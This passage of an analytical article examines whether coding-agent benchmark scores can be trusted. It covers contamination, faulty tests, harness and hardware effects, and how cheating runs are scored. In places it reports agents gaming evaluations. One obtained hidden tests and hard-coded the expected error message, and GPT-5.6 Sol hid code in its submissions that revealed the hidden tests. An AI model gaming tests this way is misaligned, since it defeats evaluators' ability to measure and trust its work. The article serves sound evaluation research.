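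Stricter isolation also removes legitimate help. Bug reports often link to other pages or include screenshots, and *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its ban on fetching web pages can keep an agent from seeing them. The study also forbids agents to inspect the version history. Where it cannot enforce this ban, it counts a successful run as a failure if the log shows that the agent inspected the history, even if the agent saw only changes made before the bug report.

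Gupta and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the earlier history and deleting only what came later. Superconductor, a company that runs its own coding benchmark, did the same and also blocked GitHub. It found no reference to the merged fixes in the new logs. Only two agents, Cursor Auto and Composer 2.5, tried to fetch more history after finding it cut off. This is consistent with Composer's large drop in Cursor's own test.

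### Would a programmer look up the fix?

Someone who runs into a bug in an open-source library usually searches for it online. If the project has already published a fix, using it is normally the right decision, because writing a new one would take longer and the result might be worse. An agent that does the same isn't being dishonest unless its instructions forbid it.

In one of Cursor's runs, an agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data files. It tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on the machine, but that copy already included the fix. When the bug didn't appear, the agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and looked for the solution. A good programmer might have reasoned the same way. Another agent obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the exact error message they checked for, which no user would want.

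People use SWE-bench Pro to predict how an agent will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Those bugs have no published fix to find, so solving a task by looking one up is no evidence of that ability, even if the agent did nothing wrong by searching. If the claim is about maintaining software with every available resource, searching is part of the skill, and an evaluation should leave the web open. Jain accepts this and asks evaluators to decide what they want to measure before they design the harness. But even an open-web test would need some bugs without a published fix, or it would mostly measure searching.

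### Answers remembered from training

OpenAI first noticed signs of memorised answers when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and dated it to around Django 4.1 or 4.2.

If all 31 successes came from memory, memory contributed 6.2 points on this 500-task benchmark, and it may have helped on easier tasks too. Django's release notes also describe the edit_only parameter, so the model's knowledge of it does not prove that the benchmark was in its training data. Either way, the model could use information published after the bug report.

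To look for memorised answers more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. GPT-5 had the task description, the gold patch and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each response. A judge model rated how much new information about the task the responses contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

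All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that one fix changed and quoted a comment from it word for word. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks produced such results, so the probe shows that contamination exists but not how much it contributes to the score. Fifteen turns of questioning by someone who knows the answer may also draw out memorized material that would not affect an ordinary run.

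The same probe found rarer and milder contamination on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. This was one of OpenAI's reasons for recommending Pro in February 2026. Four months later, Cursor found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in most of its successes on the same benchmark. Models can show little memorization of a benchmark's answers even when agents can look them up.

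### Telling recall from reasoning

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, looked for memory in ordinary attempts instead. Claude Opus 4.6 solved each of nine Verified tasks five times, in separate sessions with no shared history. Song assumed that a model will repeat a memorised answer and vary one that it works out. The contamination score combines three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

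- score = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − σ)

Here g is the average similarity to the gold patch, d is the diversity of the five answers, and σ is how much that similarity varies. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as contaminated.

On two Django tasks, the five answers were identical and close to the gold patch, and they arrived within six seconds without any analysis. The model had seen only the bug report, yet its patches fitted the project's files and passed the tests, which is hard to do without remembering the files. The identical answers alone are not surprising, because both fixes are only a few lines long.

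The third task above the threshold is less convincing evidence of contamination. The model's answers were almost identical to each other but had a similarity of only 0.28 to the gold patch, for a score of 0.64. Under this formula, a model that always gives the same answer starts with 0.5 points and needs a similarity of just 0.2 to count as contaminated. Most of the tasks that Song classified as genuine reasoning had a similarity above 0.2.

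Song also calls one of three earlier contamination labels a false positive, because Opus 4.6 reached five different solutions by reasoning. Both findings may be correct, since OpenAI based the label on questioning Opus 4.5, an older model, and a model can memorize part of a fix without using it.

Another way to detect memory is to look for details the agent had no other way of knowing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tried this with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. While working, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list its instructions, the newer model included all four vocal ranges from the hidden test, although the task gave none. Textbooks give conventional vocal ranges, so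 this example could be partly general knowledge. The difference between the two models is better evidence, though both counts come from an automatic judge.

Researchers can also change a familiar task and see whether the agent still solves it. On 89 tasks from Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or the starting code changed, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Memorisation would produce such drops, but so would changes that made the tasks harder. A control group of programmers or models that had never seen the original tasks would help to separate the two explanations.

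### Giving memorised answers no credit

The clearest cases of memorisation come from *base models*, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four of them questions from 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other test questions in their original order, with the answers. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9.1%.

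The study then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every reproduced question as wrong:

| Base model | Average score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, and its HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7%. This is the same kind of subtraction as taking 55 points from Opus 4.8, and it has the same weakness, because a model might have solved some of these questions without having memorised them. We can learn almost nothing from ERNIE's drop about how well it programs.

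The adjustment also depends heavily on what counts as a match. HumanEval+ takes its problems from HumanEval and adds more tests, and its reference solutions can differ. Because the study required both the question and the reference solution to match in full, it found that ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+. ERNIE therefore gets nearly full credit for these problems on HumanEval+ but almost none on HumanEval.

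## What happens to high scores when the tests themselves are wrong?

On the Django task that GPT-5.2 solved, an agent that fixed the problem without adding the edit_only parameter would have failed the tests. Remembering the original fix helps most when the tests check for something the description leaves open, so what a high score means depends partly on how good the tests are.

### Rejecting correct code and accepting wrong code

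Overly strict tests reject correct code, which makes scores too low. *Low-coverage tests* check too little, so they accept incomplete or wrong code and make scores too high.

OpenAI gives an example of the first fault from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue was a request for pylint's diagram tool to show the types that programmers had declared for their variables. The original fix put part of this work into a new function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. If an agent's code draws the right diagrams but its function has a different name, the tests fail with an import error before checking any diagrams.

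A second example comes from SymPy, the algebra library. Its function nthroot_mod looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function leaves out the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original pull request fixed this bug and two others, and its tests cover all three, but the task description describes only this one. OpenAI's models often fixed it and then failed the tests for the other two.

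Both kinds of test reject work that does what the description asks, although OpenAI's original names for them, "narrow" and "wide", make them sound like opposites. In its later audit, OpenAI calls the problem with wide tests an underspecified prompt, which is a better name because a fuller description would solve it.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give another SymPy example, this time of the opposite fault. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating the point (1, 2) raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The original fix corrected the faulty check, while one agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The patch removed the error and passed the tests, but it also let SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

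### OpenAI's audit of the hardest Verified tasks

OpenAI audited only the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem an engineer raised.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce unstated implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
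| Tests check functions missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. If the other 362 tasks have no such faults, 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed. The true share is probably higher, since a model can consistently solve a task whose tests would reject other correct solutions.

Auditing tasks that o3 often failed was a good way to find overly strict tests, but not low-coverage ones. If a test accepted almost any patch, o3 would have passed it every time and the task would not have been in the audit. The audit therefore provides very little evidence about how often Verified accepts wrong code.

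### What a score of 97% implies

With 82 flawed tasks, at most 418 of the 500 are sound. An agent that solved all of the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones would score at most 83.6%. The leading system scored 97.0%, or 485 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones, plus one more for each sound task it failed.

An agent can pass a flawed test innocently. The pylint tests also import a function called get_visibility, and an agent that finds it in the project might well name its own function get_annotation. On the SymPy task, an agent that rewrote nthroot_mod thoroughly could fix the two unmentioned bugs along the way. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 runs. So 83.6% is the estimated score of an agent that does everything the descriptions ask but never happens to match an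 unstated detail, not a strict limit.

Luck alone is a poor explanation for 67 passes, however. If an agent had a 50% chance of matching the expected detail on each flawed task, it would pass about 41 of the 82, and 67 would be almost six standard deviations above that. Even with a 70% chance, it would pass 67 or more only about 1% of the time. Either the agent is very good at predicting what the original programmers did, or it remembers what they did, or OpenAI's reviewers were too quick to call tasks flawed, and we can't tell which from the score.

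### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro gives agents more information than Verified does. Its task descriptions list requirements and interfaces, often including the names and messages that the tests require. This should prevent failures like the one in pylint, but the descriptions can also be wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the description specified one space and the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

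OpenAI started with all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and picked out 286 tasks that might be broken. Two groups then reviewed these 286:

- AI agents built on Codex examined each task several times. They could run the tests and inspect the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review counted 200 tasks as broken.
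- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own judgment from the description, the tests and the gold patch before they could consult the filter's analysis. This review counted 249 tasks as broken.

The two reviews assigned overlapping fault categories in 74% of cases. OpenAI also reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. If the flagged tasks are the 200 that the agents flagged, the engineers agreed that all of them were broken and added about 49 more.

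Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so both counts omit any broken tasks among them. The filter also used the models' attempts, which make strict tests easier to notice than weak ones, because a reasonable solution that fails draws more attention than an attempt that passes.

### Why the ceiling on Pro is not 70%

OpenAI summarises its two counts as about 30% of tasks broken. Some of these tasks have low-coverage tests, which an agent can pass with a correct solution and sometimes with a wrong one. Those tasks raise scores and should not reduce the maximum achievable score, so a score above 70% is not necessarily suspect.

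| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Mainly low-coverage tests | 30 (4.1%) | 69 (9.4%) |
| Other faults | 170 | 180 |
| Tasks left after removing only the other faults | 561 | 551 |
| Ceiling | 76.7% | 75.4% |

The two reviews' totals differ by 49 tasks, mostly because of low-coverage tasks, whose tests are too weak. Without those, the totals differ by only ten, and the reviews have similar counts of tasks that reject correct solutions or mislead the agent.

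OpenAI's highest reported pass rate on Pro is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. That is 26 tasks above the ceiling from the agent review and 36 above the ceiling from the engineers. Using 70% as the ceiling would have raised the excess to about 75 tasks and made the score look much more suspicious than it is.

The corrected ceiling is still rough. Engineers often gave a task several labels, so a task counted as low-coverage may also have an overly strict test. Agents can pass some of the other broken tasks by guessing, as on Verified. The best way to avoid these problems is to remove every broken task from both the numerator and the denominator. By the engineers' count, this leaves 482 tasks, and a perfect agent could score 100%.

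### Do other researchers find the same faults?

Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, states that its preparation of the Pro tasks preserves the original challenge "while ensuring solvability". OpenAI's audit contradicts this for many tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) reports that another project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, though a repaired task was not necessarily badly broken. Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified but now labels it "Flawed" on its SWE-bench page.

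Aggarwal and Hu also tried to find overly strict tests without expert reviewers. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests of each task, but not the gold patch. Each model judged whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write from the description would pass the tests, and scored the task from 1 to 4. Aggarwal and Hu flagged the tasks that both models scored 3 or higher.

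They checked this method on 206 tasks that had already been classified using other evidence. It flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu's review flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). Both counts are higher than OpenAI's counts of tasks whose tests reject correct work. Aggarwal and Hu reviewed every task, not just suspicious ones, and used a broader criterion. They counted a task as overly strict if its tests reject at least one reasonable fix, even if most developers would have made the choice the tests expect.

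On Verified, the top 30 public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The method flagged 85% of the tasks that no submission solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of submissions solved. As scores approach 100%, agents therefore gain their last points mostly on tasks with questionable tests. A system that scores 97% has passed at least 102 of the 117 flagged tasks.

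### Loosening the tests

A low success rate doesn't prove the tests are wrong, because the flagged tasks could be harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a language model rewrite the tests of flagged tasks to accept other reasonable fixes. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the tests for the issue but had broken nothing else.

One task was to make a web page's username field show a maximum length again. The original test required the program to store the number 255, but many patches stored the text "255", which produces the same web page. Under the rewritten test, 22 of the 23 regraded patches passed.

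Overall, 61% of the failed patches passed the loosened tests. But loosening any test lets more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of those, the patches they inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% may be wrong in the same way, so 61% is an upper limit on the share of rejected patches that were correct.

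A pylint task shows both the benefit and the danger of loosening a test. The issue is a request for pylint to follow a standard for storing data, and it includes the folder that this standard prescribes. The original test requires a different folder, meant for temporary files. All of the top 30 submissions failed that test and passed the loosened one. But the loosened test would also accept a folder such as /tmp/pylint, which nothing in the issue supports.

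If all the newly accepted patches counted as correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank.

### Wrong patches that pass

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong patches. They had GPT-4o write additional tests, ran the agents' patches and the gold patches against them, and reviewed the tasks where the two behaved differently. They found 26 Verified tasks with insufficient tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 were wrong.

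SWE-bench's grading software also had a fault. It reads test results from a text log, and its parser misread results that ran over several lines. A corrected parser exposed 79 wrong patches on Verified, almost all of them different from the first 92. Altogether, 169 wrong patches had counted as passes, and correcting this changed 11 places on the leaderboard.

SWE-bench also runs only the tests in files that the original pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all of the developers' tests on passing patches from three agents, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average. They then used a language model to write tests to reveal differences between each patch and the original fix, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. Some of these may still be correct, because an issue can leave details of the behavior open. The team examined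 77 of them and judged 22 to be certainly incorrect. Combining both kinds of error, they estimate that the reported scores were about 6 points too high.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, arrived at a larger figure with a more aggressive method. It has two stages:

1. A language model writes tests for parts of the code that are connected to the fix but that the existing tests never run.
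2. A model then writes patches that are deliberately wrong but look plausible. If one of them passes, the model writes another test to catch it.

This produced stronger tests for Verified, and the team ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 submissions. But the new tests were too strict on 53 tasks because they required details of the gold patch. The team corrected these tests by hand and published the results with and without the 53 tasks.

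| | Without the 53 tasks | With the 53 tasks, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Passing patches rejected | 1,683 (15.2%) | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Average drop in score | 11.2 points | 14.6 points |
| Submissions that changed rank | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Correlation between old and new rankings | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The top submission fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 submissions changed rank, which is less striking given that neighbouring entries were already too close to separate statistically. When Yu and colleagues ran the older UTBoost tests on the same patches, scores fell by only 0.7 points on average, yet 24 submissions changed rank. The correlation of 0.82 is more informative because it shows that the broad order survived, although the order near the top did not.

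Some of the rejected patches may be correct. One issue required Django to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The stronger tests include a non-text password, such as a number, and 25 patches fail because, unlike the gold patch, they don't convert it. If the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, it is debatable whether Django has to accept them, and a competent developer might reasonably leave out the conversion. By Aggarwal and Hu's standard, the new test could itself be too strict.

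Yu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. The rest had smaller faults, such as mishandled types or limits. None of the published categories covers correct patches that the new tests rejected, so their review cannot show how often that happened.

Hard tasks can also have weak tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the same method lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on Verified.

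The two faults may partly cancel in the total score. Among the top 30 Verified submissions, looser tests would add at most 45 tasks for the median submission, and stronger tests would remove about 73 on average. Even if these numbers were equal, wrong patches would still pass and correct ones would still fail, and the errors would not cancel equally for every agent.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

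Stronger tests still check only what code does, but a project's maintainers also have to read and maintain it. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR asked four maintainers of three Verified projects to review 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told who had written each patch.

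The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had passed the tests and already been merged into the projects. METR treats 68% as the best achievable result and divides the models' merge rates by it. A model with a merge rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the test score was 34.9 points higher than the raw merge rate and 24.2 points higher than the adjusted rate. These figures imply that about 58% of the AI attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

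The adjustment adds uncertainty because it is based on only 47 patches. The 95% confidence interval for the human merge rate runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted gap could be anywhere from 15 to 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so some of this variation may reflect how strict each reviewer was.

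Reviewers could reject a patch because it did not solve the issue, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor, for example if it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are functional failures. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The reasons varied by model. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that fewer patches failed the tests and more drew complaints about quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

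METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable. If patches more than 80% of the way there count as successes, the raw gap shrinks from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Some rejections were therefore over minor problems, but many patches that passed the tests needed substantial work.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might fix many of the style complaints. The gap appeared to grow by 9.6 points a year, but this trend was only weakly significant and mostly disappeared when METR left out GPT-5, the only model that was not the best on the benchmark when it was released.

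The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one issue, which suggests that overly strict tests are less of a problem than the audits indicate. By comparison, Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would accept about a third of the failed attempts by the top 30 submissions. But METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. The maintainers may also have rejected some working patches for their style, as they did with passing ones. Their result is a reason not to treat every patch that passes a loosened test as correct, but it does not refute OpenAI's audits.

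## Can scores from different harnesses and benchmark versions be compared?

When maintainers repair a benchmark's faulty tests, an agent's score can change even though the agent hasn't. Two companies can also get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark version if they use different software or time limits. Readers usually see only the benchmark's name and a percentage.

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined the announcements of four models released in the same week of September 2026. The reported scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark in which agents add features to existing software, were 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Nobody had tested the four in a single experiment. Google and Meta ran their own models and took their competitors' scores from a public leaderboard, and Marie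 found strong signs that OpenAI had borrowed figures too. Scores for the same model can also differ widely between announcements. On AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 scores 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's.

Developers often can't compare a new model's scores even with those of their own previous model. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 model cards (the reports developers publish with new models) from seven developers. Only a third of a card's results for agents used the same benchmark, version, subset and harness as the card for that developer's previous flagship.

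### What can change under one name

| What changes | How it moves the score |
|---|---|
| Task set | Dropping tasks that every agent solves lowers all scores, and dropping impossible ones raises them |
| Tests | Looser tests raise scores and stricter ones lower them |
| Harness | Better tools and prompts raise the score, by an amount that depends on the model |
| Network access | Documentation raises the score, and so do published fixes |
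| Time and token budget | A tight limit turns unfinished work into failures |
| Hardware | Too little memory crashes programs, and plenty of it allows heavier methods |
| Number of attempts | Counting the best of several attempts raises the score |
| Rule for cheating | Counting exploits as passes helps the agents that use them most |

Some of these effects can be calculated with simple arithmetic. An agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks scores 60%, but if the maintainers drop ten tasks that everyone solves, the same agent scores 50 out of 90, or 56%. Other effects vary too much between models to calculate in advance. In Cursor's test, for example, closing off the network and the project history lowered some models' scores much more than others'.

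### The same model in two harnesses

CAIS runs all models on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model only a command line. To check this setup, CAIS also ran three OpenAI models in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and compared the results with the companies' published figures.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Published by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
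| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

CAIS says the advantage of Codex ranges from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. The first figure must mean percentage points, since GPT-5.4's increase from 50.5% to 54.7% is a gain of 4.2 points but a relative improvement of 8%. The second is harder to check because CAIS lists no scores for GPT-5. The largest gap in its table is 14.7 points, for GPT-5.4 nano.

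Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher in CAIS's plain harness than in Anthropic's own test. If both tests ran each of the 731 tasks once, the standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points, so it may be due to chance. The choice of scores does change how Opus 4.6 compares with GPT-5.4, though. GPT-5.4 is 4.3 points ahead by the developers' figures but 6.2 points behind in Terminus-2.

It is reasonable to compare models either in the harnesses their developers built for them or in a shared harness, depending on the question. The first comparison is more useful to someone choosing between two products. Someone studying the models themselves would prefer a shared harness, although it can still suit one model better than another. Running every model in every harness would answer both questions but cost more. Epoch AI lists its Terminal-Bench results by combination of model and agent software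 for this reason.

### When a harness reverses the order

If Codex added the same number of points to every model, the choice of harness would change the scores but not the ranking. Statisticians speak of an *interaction* when the effect of one factor depends on another, in this case when a harness helps some models more than others. For models A and B and harnesses 1 and 2, it is the difference between the two models' gains:

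- interaction = [score of A in 2 − score of A in 1] − [score of B in 2 − score of B in 1]

Suppose that B leads A in harness 1. The order reverses in harness 2 if the interaction is larger than B's lead.

In CAIS's runs, switching from Terminus-2 to Codex raised nano's score by 14.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 4.2. The 10.5-point difference between these gains is almost three standard errors, so it is probably real. GPT-5.4 still scored higher than nano in Codex because it had led by 13.1 points in Terminus-2. Nano scored 0.9 points below mini in Terminus-2 and 1.4 points above it in Codex, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

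Liu and colleagues found larger interactions between model and harness among the public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Agentless and EPAM's AI/Run swapped rank when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, and the difference between their scores shifted by 15.1 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine harnesses. Six of the nine interactions tested remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

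Different teams submitted these results at different times, and some probably put more effort into tuning their harness for a particular model, so the comparisons are not controlled experiments. Even submissions with the same model and the same named harness differed by a median of 5.4 points. EPAM's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Luck alone can't explain a range that wide, so EPAM must have changed its harness or settings between submissions.

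### Slow agents and weak agents

A harness can also lower a score by making the agent slower. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran GPT-5.4 in Codex and in Terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where every task has a time limit. The model scored about 20 points higher in Codex. When they extended the limits to 32 times their normal length, the gap closed. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

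Most of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in speed. Under the normal limits, more than half of all failed runs had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, so a longer limit would help some harnesses much more than others.

The same model's scores in the same two harnesses differed by 20 points here and by 4.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task. A harness correction calculated on one benchmark will not apply to another.

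According to VentureBeat, agents that ran longer or used more tokens did not consistently solve more DeepSWE tasks. That comparison is between different agents, whereas Buchanan and colleagues gave the same agents more time.

Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has allowed eight hours for every task, and the strongest models now rarely run out of time. This removes an arbitrary influence on the scores, but the pass rate no longer reflects whether an agent finishes in ten minutes or seven hours, which would matter to users waiting for the result.

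### How much memory the computer has

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the computing resources. In the strictest of the six settings, the recommended memory and processing power for each task was a hard limit, and the system stopped any run that exceeded it. The most generous setting had no limit.

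| Limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended resources, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended resources | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that level raised the score by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra memory must have let the agent solve tasks it could not have solved before.

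One task requires a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install a large collection of data-science libraries and run out of memory under a strict limit before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A strict limit favours the second group, even if both groups would have solved the task on an ordinary computer.

In a test of 227 SWE-bench tasks, each run ten times, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but it did not measure this formally.

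### Small leads and large side effects

Differences between harnesses matter less when the agents' scores are far apart. In September 2024, the ten best entries on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard spanned 19.2 points, so an error of 4 points would have left most of the order intact. Dong and colleagues found that the span was down to 3.6 points by September 2026. Neighbouring entries were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart and never more than 1.4. A change of harness changed GPT-5.4's score by 4 points, and a difference that large could move the tenth entry to the top.

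Those entries scored between 76% and 80%, which leaves plenty of room for a harness to raise the score. Near 100%, differences between harnesses and between models both have less effect on the score, so a harness that would add ten points at 50% might add only one at 97%. But one point exceeds the 0.8-point gap between scores of 97.0% and 96.2%, so the harness could still decide which agent comes first.

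The harness's effect on scores near the ceiling has to be measured. Dan and colleagues found that the harness mattered much less than the model on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, and in SpecBench the search method also mattered much less than the model. Neither result justifies ignoring the harness when the lead is under a point.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR estimates a *50% time horizon* rather than a percentage of tasks solved. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the estimate depended mainly on how it scored cheating.

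Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its harness. In some runs, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
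| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, it might have solved anywhere from none to all of those five tasks, so the share it could have solved honestly is between 20% and 70%. Leaving the five runs out assumes that their tasks were about as hard for the model as the others, which is wrong if it cheats mostly when it is stuck.

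Leaving out the cheating runs removed all of METR's results for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is almost 900 times the lower end. METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Estimates of 71 or 270 hours therefore refer to tasks far longer than any METR used.

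The rule for scoring cheating also affects how Sol ranks. Transformer reports that under the standard rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put Sol's estimate far above its standard result, but fairly ranking it above Mythos would require rescoring Mythos's runs the same way.

METR does not call any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

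### Replacing a third of an index

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that averages three benchmark scores with equal weight. The first version, in May 2026, used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard version of SWE-Bench Pro, and a set of questions about existing code. In June, DeepSWE replaced SWE-Bench Pro.

The two benchmarks test different work. DeepSWE gives agents a brief request instead of detailed requirements, and its solutions need about 5.5 times as much code, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. People wrote its problems and tests from scratch instead of taking them from finished pull requests.

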